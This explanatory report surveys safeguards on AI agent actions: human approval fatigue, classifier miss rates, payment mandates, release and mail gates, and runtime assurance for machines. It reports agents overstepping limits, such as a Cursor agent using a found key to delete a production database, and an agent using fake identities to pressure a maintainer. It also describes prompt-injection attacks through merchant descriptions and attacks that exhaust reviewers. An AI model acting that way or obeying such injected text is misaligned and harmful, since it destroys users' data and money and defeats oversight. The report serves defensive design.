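Human approval can be a weak safeguard against a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic tested it with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, because people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones. But even the early rate was low, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

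The testers also caught few of the classifier's mistakes, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. In that setting, having a person review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study has important limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and might have been more careful on their own systems. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the results, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe but points out that 11% of the commands still got past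 the classifier. He would rather limit what an agent can reach.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users and tasks.

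Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people make real decisions when they get one readable proposal instead of a long series of commands, although they may be rejecting plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything if almost everything were harmless.

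Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

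People do better with clearer prompts and shorter sessions, at least in a simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including any recipient or amount. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the overreach was mild, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and much more frequent than dangerous commands usually are.

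Yan also found that sending the right cases to a person may not be enough to stop overreach. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. A third group wrote their own rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

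An organisation that depends on human approval therefore has to protect its reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited budget and finds that a gate can become less safe when it refers more actions to a person. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them, rotating reviewers between tasks, and excluding reviewers who benefit from the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts could show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a standing preference, since people may be approving out of habit or under pressure to deliver.

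Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. It lists reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step.

### Ten thousand actions a day

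Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 actions a day to a gate, and 10 of them are dangerous. With Anthropic's March figures for both stages:

- dangerous actions that pass: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, or about two a day
- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 a day

The gate blocks about 48 actions a day, of which only eight are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are therefore false alarms, even though the classifier blocks only one harmless action in 250, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. Someone reviewing the blocks will mostly see false alarms and may get used to overruling the classifier.

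Stage one alone would let through about 0.7 dangerous actions a day and block about 850 harmless ones. Each day, adding stage two avoids roughly 810 of those false alarms but misses about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm may delay the agent by only a few seconds while it tries something else, and a deleted file with a backup may take an hour to restore, so stage two is worthwhile in that case. It probably isn't if the miss destroys the only copy of a customer database.

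If a single missed action is irreversible, the chance of any miss matters more than the daily average. At a 17% miss rate, and assuming misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 dangerous actions passes each day is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. About 620 would pass over a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a miss rate of about 0.03%, far below any that Anthropic has reported for real overeager actions.

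Irreversible actions therefore need more than a better classifier. A fixed rule can forbid them, a backup or a delay can make them reversible, or a person can review them separately. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which would be 80 of the 10,000. At five minutes each, reviewing those 80 would take one person almost seven hours a day, which is expensive but possible. Nobody could review all 10,000 that carefully.

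The calculation also combines the 0.4% rate, measured on the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees, with the 17% rate, measured on a small collection of overeager actions. Neither set represents another company's agents. If most of the dangerous actions were data leaks like the synthetic ones, a 5.7% miss rate would mean about 0.6 misses a day. False alarms could also be far more common. Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of authorised actions on the simulated banking and messaging tasks that Yang and colleagues used, which would mean about 1,200 blocks a day. An overseer should measure both rates on a sample of the organisation's own actions before relying on either.

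### Checking before or after

Checking every action before it runs takes time. In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action spent about eight seconds on each one and still let through 40% of the overreach. At that speed, 10,000 approvals would take about 22 hours.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that if every step needs approval, the system becomes unusably slow or its operators start bypassing the controls. It recommends requiring approval only for consequential steps and letting routine, reversible work proceed within preset limits while software logs it. The article offers no measurements, and its objection applies much more strongly to checks by humans or models than to fixed rules, such as a cap on every payment, that take milliseconds to check.

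Whether a slower check should come before or after the action depends mainly on whether the effect can be undone and whether it reaches anyone outside:

| Action | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading routine files the task needs | Afterwards, on a sample | Nothing changes and the information stays inside |
| Editing files under version control | Afterwards, before anyone uses them | A reviewer can restore the earlier version |
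| Reading sensitive or regulated data | Before | Nobody can make the agent's earlier access not have happened |
| Sending information outside the organisation | Before | The recipient may keep or forward it |
| Deleting data that has no backup | Before | No copy remains |
| Changing the agent's permissions or the gate's rules | Before | The change weakens every later check |
| Using an unfamiliar tool | Before | There is no record of what it normally does |

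Reviewing actions afterwards works only if someone does it while the effects can still be undone. If an agent makes 500 edits a day and a reviewer reads a random 50, the reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a single bad edit. A company that keeps backups for 30 days has that long to find a wrongful deletion. When a review finds a problem, the overseer can remove a tool, narrow the agent's permissions or require approval before that kind of action.

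## Gates for payments, software releases and messages

The time available to undo an agent's action depends mostly on the channel. A company can withdraw a bad software release in minutes and has months to dispute a card payment, but it can't take back an email that somebody has read. Banks, software teams and mail administrators built controls around these differences long before agents existed, and most of those controls also work for agents. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise points companies that deploy agents towards established controls that don't depend on a model's judgment.

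### Payments

A payment usually has two stages, authorisation and settlement. Authorisation is the decision to pay. For a card payment, the bank that issued the card confirms that the account can cover the amount and sets that sum aside. Settlement is the transfer of the money between banks, which for a card normally follows a day or more later. Before settlement, the merchant can cancel the payment and the bank releases the sum. Even after settlement, the cardholder can usually dispute the charge for several months.

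Payments made by other methods are harder to reverse. Once a bank transfer reaches the recipient's account, the sender can generally get the money back only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates, and an instant transfer arrives in seconds. With a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, the payer can't recall a transfer after the network has recorded it. An agent that sometimes pays the wrong supplier is therefore safer with a card than with an instant transfer, even if both have identical gates.

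A gate at the bank receives the paying account, the receiving account, the amount, the time and any reference the payer typed. This information doesn't show whether the goods arrived, whether the invoice is genuine or who first asked for the payment.

A list of approved payees works well here. The gate only has to compare account numbers, and an agent's mistaken payments can go only to parties the company already deals with. Judgment is still needed when somebody adds a payee or changes an account number, so the agent shouldn't be able to do either alone.

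### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion from the bank's account there. They sent the requests over SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment orders. The New York Fed later said in its defense that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions, according to Fortune's *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). As a gate, authentication could establish only that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's connection, not that anyone at the bank had decided to send them.

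The thieves sent 35 payment orders. The Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million, and stopped the other 30. Four of the five, worth about $81 million, went to accounts in the Philippines, and most of that money disappeared. The fifth, for $20 million, went to a supposed non-profit in Sri Lanka, and that money was returned.

Press reports seem to disagree about the fifth order. Fortune (2016) reported that four requests went through and a fifth "got held up", while a later Fortune article (2016), citing an internal Bangladesh Bank document, said the Fed had cleared all five. Both reports could be correct if the Fed released the fifth payment and a bank further along the route stopped it.

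Luck stopped most of the rest. The orders named a Philippine bank branch whose address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a tanker and a shipping firm under US sanctions on Iran. BusinessLIVE (2016) reported that the match concerned the Fed and made it look harder. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the thieves had written "fandation" for "foundation". The first of those Fortune articles credits Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, with querying the name, while FA Magazine credits the receiving bank in Sri Lanka.

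The Fed stopped 30 of the 35 orders, a miss rate of 14%, but it deserves little credit for that. It mainly checked for money laundering and sanctioned names, according to Fortune (2016), and it often held requests to correct typing and formatting errors. None of these checks can establish whether the account holder wants to pay. The losses could have been several times larger if the branch had been on a street with a different name.

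An approved-payee list would have been a better check. The Philippine accounts had lain unused from May 2015 until the day of the theft, so Bangladesh Bank can't have paid them before. A list of its previous payees, kept in New York where the thieves couldn't edit it, would have stopped all four payments.

The theft also succeeded because the warnings arrived when hardly anyone was there to read them. The transfers went out on a Thursday, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend. The Fed sent two messages that day about doubtful payment instructions, but the central bank had few staff at work and a faulty printer, and took two days to discover the fraud. The central bank asked the Philippine bank to freeze the money on the following Monday, which was a holiday there for Chinese New Year. By the time the Philippine bank received the request on Tuesday, somebody had withdrawn about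 $58 million.

### Holding periods and second signatures

A holding period delays a payment after approval so that someone can still cancel it. Let h be the length of the hold, d the time it takes somebody to notice a bad payment and c the time needed to cancel it. The hold helps only if

h > d + c

In the Bangladesh case, d was about two days. A 24-hour hold would have expired on the Friday, before anyone noticed. A hold of two working days on the account holder's calendar would have lasted until Monday. The length of the hold matters less than whether the right person learns of the payment during it, so the notice should go by a route that doesn't depend on the system making the payment.

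Holding every invoice would annoy suppliers. A reasonable compromise is to hold the first payment to a new payee, any payment to a changed account number, and any payment above a set amount. The amount threshold would not catch payments kept just below it.

Under dual control, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if both people miss it. The invoice agent can easily prepare payments, and a person with a separate login on a separate device releases them.

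Dual control fails when preparing and releasing a payment both run through one compromised system. Police in Bangladesh suspected that a recent installation had given the thieves a way into the bank's SWIFT servers. Someone who controls such a server may be able to send orders that no clerk prepared or released. Having a second agent release payments is also a weak check if it runs the same model and reads the same invoice as the first, because a hidden instruction that deceives one will probably deceive the other. Whoever releases the payment should compare it with the purchase order and the account number on file instead of relying on the agent's summary.

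The approval must also apply to one exact payment. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a login system for agents that does this with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed content. The user signs a list of what the agent may do and which of those actions need fresh approval. When the agent reaches one of those actions, the approver signs a fingerprint of the request, which includes the action itself, so an agent approved to pay $420 couldn't use that approval to pay $4,200.

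Even this arrangement depends on the person's attention, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. A finance clerk who releases ten payments a day may well do better than a programmer who clicks through dozens of prompts, but this needs to be tested by planting a few wrong payments.

### What a signed mandate proves

The company that runs the invoice agent can compare a payment with the clerk's request because it holds both. An online shop that receives an order from somebody else's agent has no record of what the user asked for. Payment companies are therefore developing mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The shop and the payment companies can each check the mandate.

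Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and a second version, v0.2, in April 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways to use it. When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the final checkout. The agent then prepares two mandates, one for the merchant and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an item or a price. The user reviews the purchase for approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code, not a language model, must control. The user's wallet then checks the payment mandate before it releases a way to pay, and the merchant checks that its mandate matches the checkout it signed.

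When the user is away, the agent needs authority in advance. The user signs an "open" mandate containing a set of constraints K, such as a maximum of $120 and three permitted shops, along with the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate m for a particular purchase. Those who verify it accept m only if the signatures are valid and

k(m) = true for every constraint k in K

This is a fixed rule like those Progent applies to tool calls, but the shop and the payment companies do the checking, so the agent can't get around it by altering its own software.

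If K is empty, every purchase meets the condition. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found this problem in AP2's sample code. The sample agent for purchases with the user present set no constraints, which leaves the user's own check of the cart as the main safeguard. The sample for autonomous purchases did set a list of payees and a range of amounts.

A valid mandate therefore proves that the holder of an accepted key approved a particular checkout or set of limits, that the purchase fits those limits as written, and that nobody altered either afterwards. This is useful evidence in a dispute, although the specification leaves dispute handling to others.

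A signed cart doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) treats mandates as strong evidence for the facts they contain, but not for a match between the cart and the request. A mismatch can arise before anyone signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rates eight of them high. In one of the 48, the agent fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the user. In another, the summary on the screen differs from the fields the user signs.

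Louck and colleagues tested two attacks that a dishonest merchant could carry out through product descriptions alone. The first made the agent fetch another customer's payment details, and worked in 90% of trials on the Google models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The second produced a validly signed cart that differed from what the user had seen, and worked in 56%. Both attacks leave a discrepancy that ordinary code can detect. The researchers blocked both attacks by tying each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each line of the cart to the listing the agent had read. These checks raised no false alarms in their tests.

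AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on constraints to limit the loss. This protects the user's money well, since an agent with a $120 limit can't spend $500 on one purchase, whatever it has read. It offers less protection against buying the wrong item, such as $119 hiking boots when the user wanted running shoes.

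Payment limits also have to be enforced when the money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied agent payments in stablecoins, where a program called a token contract makes the transfer. A mandate can name the merchant, the order, the amount and the facilitator, which is the service that submits the payment, but the token contract enforces only the fields that the user's wallet signed. Of 26,653 payment authorisations sampled on one network, 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signature submit the payment, so naming a facilitator in the mandate would not have restricted who submitted it. The paper's design adds a contract that checks the full mandate, and in testing it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. Anyone adopting mandates needs to know which of the stated limits are enforced by the system that makes the transfer.

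### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that resembles AP2 and works with it, links the card issuer, the user and the agent in a chain of signatures. In one of its examples, the user instructs the agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant when the purchase happens. Brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent that bought a child's racket could still produce a valid chain. The user's instruction can stay valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, and a shorter period leaves less time for something to go wrong.

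Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs each request to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature establishes that the request is authentic, unaltered and from an agent Visa has approved. This helps merchants tell customers' agents from malicious bots, but it doesn't prevent an approved agent from making a bad purchase.

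These schemes were still being developed in late 2026. Google and Mastercard had contributed theirs to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, as a starting point for common specifications. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, was taking comments until 30 September on a draft framework that would let companies share a record of what a user had authorised, including budgets covering several purchases. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three companies were working to make their protocols compatible. Visa launched a new version of its wallet for agents in November, according to *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

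Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test and had to build their own. Nobody yet knows how often mandates stop bad purchases in ordinary use, so for now they make more sense alongside payee lists and spending caps than in place of them.

### Software releases

A release gate receives much more information than a payment gate. It gets the full text of the change, the account that submitted it, the test results and a record of how the program was built. But it can't determine how the code will behave in untested conditions, or whether its behavior will change later.

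Two-person review requires someone other than the author to approve a change before release. If an employee asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has reviewed the code, even though two accounts were involved. The employee who set the task should therefore also count as an author. Approvals should come only from people the organisation has identified, since an agent used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer in July 2026.

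Review offers little protection if somebody can swap the program afterwards. With signed provenance, the build system signs a record of which version of the source code it used and the hash of the finished program. The release gate recomputes the hash and refuses any program that doesn't match. As with a payment mandate, a valid signature shows where something came from and that nobody has altered it, but not whether it is any good. The agent must not have access to the signing key or be able to change the build system.

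A staged rollout accepts that some faults will get past the reviewers. The new version first handles a small share of the traffic, and the rest follows only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault appears in a fraction f of requests and the first stage handles n requests, the chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Expanding the release after an hour would miss the fault most of the time. The calculation assumes that faults occur at random and that somebody notices them. Copying customer records to the wrong place can be harder to notice than a crash because it may produce no errors.

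When engineers find a fault, they roll back, which means restoring the previous version. On a company's own servers this often takes minutes. But rollback doesn't undo what the program did in the meantime, such as sending messages or overwriting records, and it can't reach copies that customers have already installed. Changes that destroy data therefore need more caution than changes to code. A team can stop using a database table first and delete it a few weeks later, once it is clear that nothing depends on it.

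### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' community site, the agent was working on a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach and delete the production database, which served real customers, and the backups were lost too.

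The missing control was a separate approval for deleting production data. Two-person review and staged rollout would have made no difference, because the agent released no software and instead used a working key to access the database directly. An agent with any credential that gives direct access to production can bypass the entire release process.

Nobody could have stopped this by watching, either. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds to judge a single action that was already waiting for their review.

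Other cases from 2026 follow a similar pattern. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one while working with unrestricted permissions, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). In October, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, and the backups failed, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). These press reports of individual cases don't show how common such accidents are, but they do suggest that owners expect too much of their backups.

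If test and production had used separate credentials, the July mistake would have ended in a refused login. When an agent does need to delete data, the system can hide the data at once and erase it a week later, which serves the same purpose as a holding period. Backups should be protected by a credential that the agent can't obtain, and someone should occasionally test restoring from them. If a company can adopt only one of these measures, protected backups are probably the best choice, because they help regardless of what caused the deletion and even if nobody notices it in time.

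### Messages

A gate on outgoing mail can receive the whole message, including the recipients, text, links and attachments. It has no information about what the recipients already believe, whom they will forward it to, or what they will do after reading it.

Recipient lists work like payee lists. An operator can restrict a customer-service agent to replying to the address that opened the conversation, which removes most chances to write to a stranger. Listing full addresses is safer than listing whole domains. The gate should also expand group addresses into individual recipients before checking them, because one harmless-looking address may deliver to 400 people.

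Attachment checks look for things a message shouldn't contain, such as card numbers, files marked confidential or records about a customer other than the recipient. These checks can't read encrypted files and may miss deliberately hidden data. It is often simpler to let the agent attach files only from a folder that a person has approved.

With delayed sending, the mail server holds each message for a short period, perhaps ten minutes for a routine reply and longer for a message to hundreds of people. The condition h > d + c applies to this holding period as well. If nobody checks the queue, the delay only makes the mail late. After delivery, recalling a message rarely works outside the sender's own organisation. The sender can still send a correction, but the reader may already have acted on the original message.

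### Why meaning is hard to check

Suppose the invoice agent, which has no permission to edit the supplier list, writes to the colleague who maintains it. The agent says that a supplier has changed banks and gives the new account number. The colleague is an approved recipient, and the message has no attachment and an ordinary tone. If the account number is wrong and the colleague enters it, the next payment passes the payment gate, because the payee is now approved, and goes to the wrong account.

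The Bangladesh theft worked the same way. The thieves sent a set of messages to the New York Fed, which moved the money.

A gate could screen the text of a message, but a false statement can look exactly like a true one, and checking it requires facts from outside the message. A message can also mislead with true statements, for instance by mentioning a supplier's two late deliveries but not the 200 that arrived on time. And a sentence that is harmless to one reader can determine what another decides.

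The third attack that Louck and colleagues tested used a single factual claim in a merchant's description, about stock or about how a product related to earlier models, to make the shopping agent switch from the cheaper item on display to a more expensive one. This worked in 73.3% of trials on one of Google's smaller models, and to some degree on all seventeen Google models tested. On one of two models from other companies, the success rate was only 1.2%. The claim contained no instruction, so training a model to reject hidden instructions wouldn't necessarily help. The resulting cart also matched the merchant's listing, so the checks that had caught the other two attacks didn't detect this one.

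These readers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a person would be misled. The researchers' defence is still useful for human readers. They stopped trying to judge the merchant's text and instead flagged spending the user hadn't authorised, so that the user could confirm it.

An organisation can also gate the actions its staff take in response to messages. Staff can telephone a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details. A second administrator can review the decision before a colleague grants an agent new permissions at the agent's request. These checks work equally well against a deceptive agent, a mistaken one and a human fraudster.

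The list of ways the agent can affect the world should therefore include the people it writes to and what each of them can do. An agent that tells customers when their parcels will arrive can do little through its readers, while one that writes every day to the finance director and the system administrators could influence them to act on almost everything the company owns.

Templates make much of the content of routine messages checkable. A payment reminder might consist of fixed wording plus an invoice number, an amount and a due date, and ordinary code can compare all three with the company's records. The agent can't explain or negotiate in a template, but many reminders don't require either. Free text can then go only to recipients whose own actions must pass a gate, or to a person who checks the facts before sending it.

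None of this covers a member of the public who reads an agent's post and acts on it, because the organisation can't put a gate on a stranger's decisions. The last opportunity to prevent harm from a public statement is before publication, so somebody still has to judge its meaning then.

### The three channels compared

| Channel | Visible facts | Hidden facts | Reversibility | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
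| Payments | Payer, payee, amount, time, and the signed limits if there is a mandate | Whether the invoice is genuine and whether the user wanted this purchase | Cancellable before settlement; disputable for months by card; often final within seconds for instant transfers and stablecoins | Approved payees and a cap enforced by the bank, with a hold and a second person's release for new or large payments |
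| Software releases | The full change, its author, the test results and the origin of the program | Behaviour in untested conditions or at a later date | Minutes for code on the company's own servers; often never for destroyed data or copies customers have installed | Review by a second person and a staged rollout, with production credentials and backups out of the agent's reach |
| Messages | Recipients, text, links and readable attachments | Whether the content is true or misleading, and what the reader will do | Until sending; afterwards only a correction is possible | Recipient limits and checked templates, with a separate gate on whatever the reader can do |

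## Gates for physical machines

Engineers put gates on machines long before anyone put them on AI agents. In an elevator, for example, interlocks keep the doors shut while the car is moving and the car still while the doors are open. An interlock responds to the measured state of the machine, so it works the same way whether a passenger, a technician or a faulty computer gave the order.

Chemical plants and refineries use a larger version, the safety instrumented system. Suppose an agent controls the heating of a tank. A separate sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve cuts off the fuel if the pressure is too high. The agent can't keep that valve open. The international standard IEC 61511 (2003), reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), defines the system as everything from the sensor to the valve, since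 a correct decision has no effect if the valve sticks. Under the standard, a process that is safe without any protective system is preferable, much as removing a route is better than guarding it.

A gate on a physical machine needs a safe action of its own and has to start it in time, because refusing a command to a moving truck doesn't stop the truck. A payment gate can just refuse, since the money then stays where it was.

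### A fallback for an untrusted controller

Run-time assurance means checking a controller's commands while the machine is running and overriding the unsafe ones. One common form is the Simplex design, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the cycle:

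1. The main controller proposes a command. This controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else that nobody has fully verified.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would reach after following the command for one short time step.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

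A next state that is harmless in itself can still fail the check in step 3. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

Let x be the current state, u the proposed command and F(x, u) the predicted next state. Let C be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, without leaving C. The command that reaches the machine is

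u if F(x, u) ∈ C, and the backup command otherwise

A machine that starts in C stays there, because every command that passes the gate leads to another state in C and the backup controller also keeps the machine there. This holds for any main controller, so a company can replace one AI model with another without repeating the proof.

Suppose an agent drives a warehouse truck towards a wall. At speed v, with brakes that slow the truck by b metres per second every second, the stopping distance is v²/2b. If d is the distance to the wall, the truck is in C when

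v²/2b ≤ d

Take v = 4 m/s and b = 2 m/s², and let the monitor check every tenth of a second.

| Distance now | Proposed command | Predicted state | Stopping distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 4.1 m/s, just under 4.1 m away | 4.2 m | Backup brakes |
| 4.5 m | Hold speed | 4 m/s, 4.1 m away | 4.0 m | Command passes |
| 4.1 m | Hold speed | 4 m/s, 3.7 m away | 4.0 m | Backup brakes |

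In the last row, the truck starts braking 4.1 m from the wall and stops 10 cm short of it. If it had started braking one step later, at 3.7 m, it would have hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) likewise states that in systems that use language models, the monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to work.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking, the truck hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s even though the monitor worked as designed. A designer could assume the floor is always wet, but then the truck would have to start braking 8 m from every wall. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this excess caution by computing the safe set for the robot's current context while it runs. Their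 design stayed safe when they introduced faults.

Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller might fly a safe circle instead. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the backup controller doesn't need verifying in advance either, provided the monitor checks each plan as the controller makes it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed.

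The US Air Force has a system on its F-16s that takes control when it predicts a crash into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the plane fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system predicted the crash without needing to determine the cause of the dive, then rolled the plane level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

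According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for that system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This order makes sense if, as one pilot said, a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system also checks its own instruments, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, a kind of accident that a gate limited to refusing actions could not cause.

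Few software agents have anything similar. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically lack both a certified operating region and a verified fallback. Doing nothing is a good fallback for a single payment, but stopping halfway through moving a customer database may be worse than finishing, so somebody has to plan how to undo the move before the agent starts.

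### How often a protective function may fail

Protective functions sometimes fail on demand (when they have to act), for example because a sensor has drifted or a valve has stuck. The standard grades them by safety integrity level, which sets how often they may fail on demand.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
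| 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The nearest equivalent for an agent's gate is its miss rate. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, which is too many for level 1. Auto mode let through 11% of the planted commands, which is also slightly too many. The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic data leaks would be within level 1.

The classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, so it cuts the number that get through roughly sixfold. The standard lets engineers credit an ordinary plant control system that wasn't built to a safety standard with reducing risk by a factor of less than ten. On these figures, the classifier deserves about as much credit as that kind of control system.

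The number of demands on a safety function also matters. If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once a year, a function that fails one time in ten allows an accident about once a decade. With ten dangerous actions a day, the same function would miss about one a day. For functions in continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 permits at most one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The company in the earlier example, with 10,000 agent actions a day, would have 1.7 misses a day, about 7,000 times that rate.

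The comparison doesn't show that a classifier with a 5.7% miss rate is as dependable as a level 1 valve. A valve usually sticks for reasons unrelated to the rise in pressure, so its failure rate applies fairly evenly to every demand. A classifier's misses are concentrated in certain kinds of action, such as destructive commands that the user seems to have approved, and it may miss those nearly every time. An agent that tries several versions of a blocked command is also more likely to find one that passes.

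In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a safety integrity level also involves requirements for design, testing and maintenance as well as a number. The text states that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, and a few dozen test cases can't replace those assessments or the other requirements.

The standard allows two functions at lower levels to replace one at a higher level, but engineers must check that no single cause would disable both. Two classifiers that each miss 17% would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but two copies of one model would make correlated errors. A payment cap at the bank is a better addition to a classifier than a second copy because it fails for different reasons.

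### Attacks on the gate and its measurements

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to disrupt a safety instrumented system, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching materials, reports that the site was a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and that the attackers aimed to disable its protection so that physical damage could follow. The attack failed, and the safety system shut the plant down safely.

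*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the malware could replace the safety system's logic without relying on an inherent flaw in the manufacturer's products. A safety controller must accept new instructions from someone, so anyone who gains that access can change its rules while the equipment keeps working normally.

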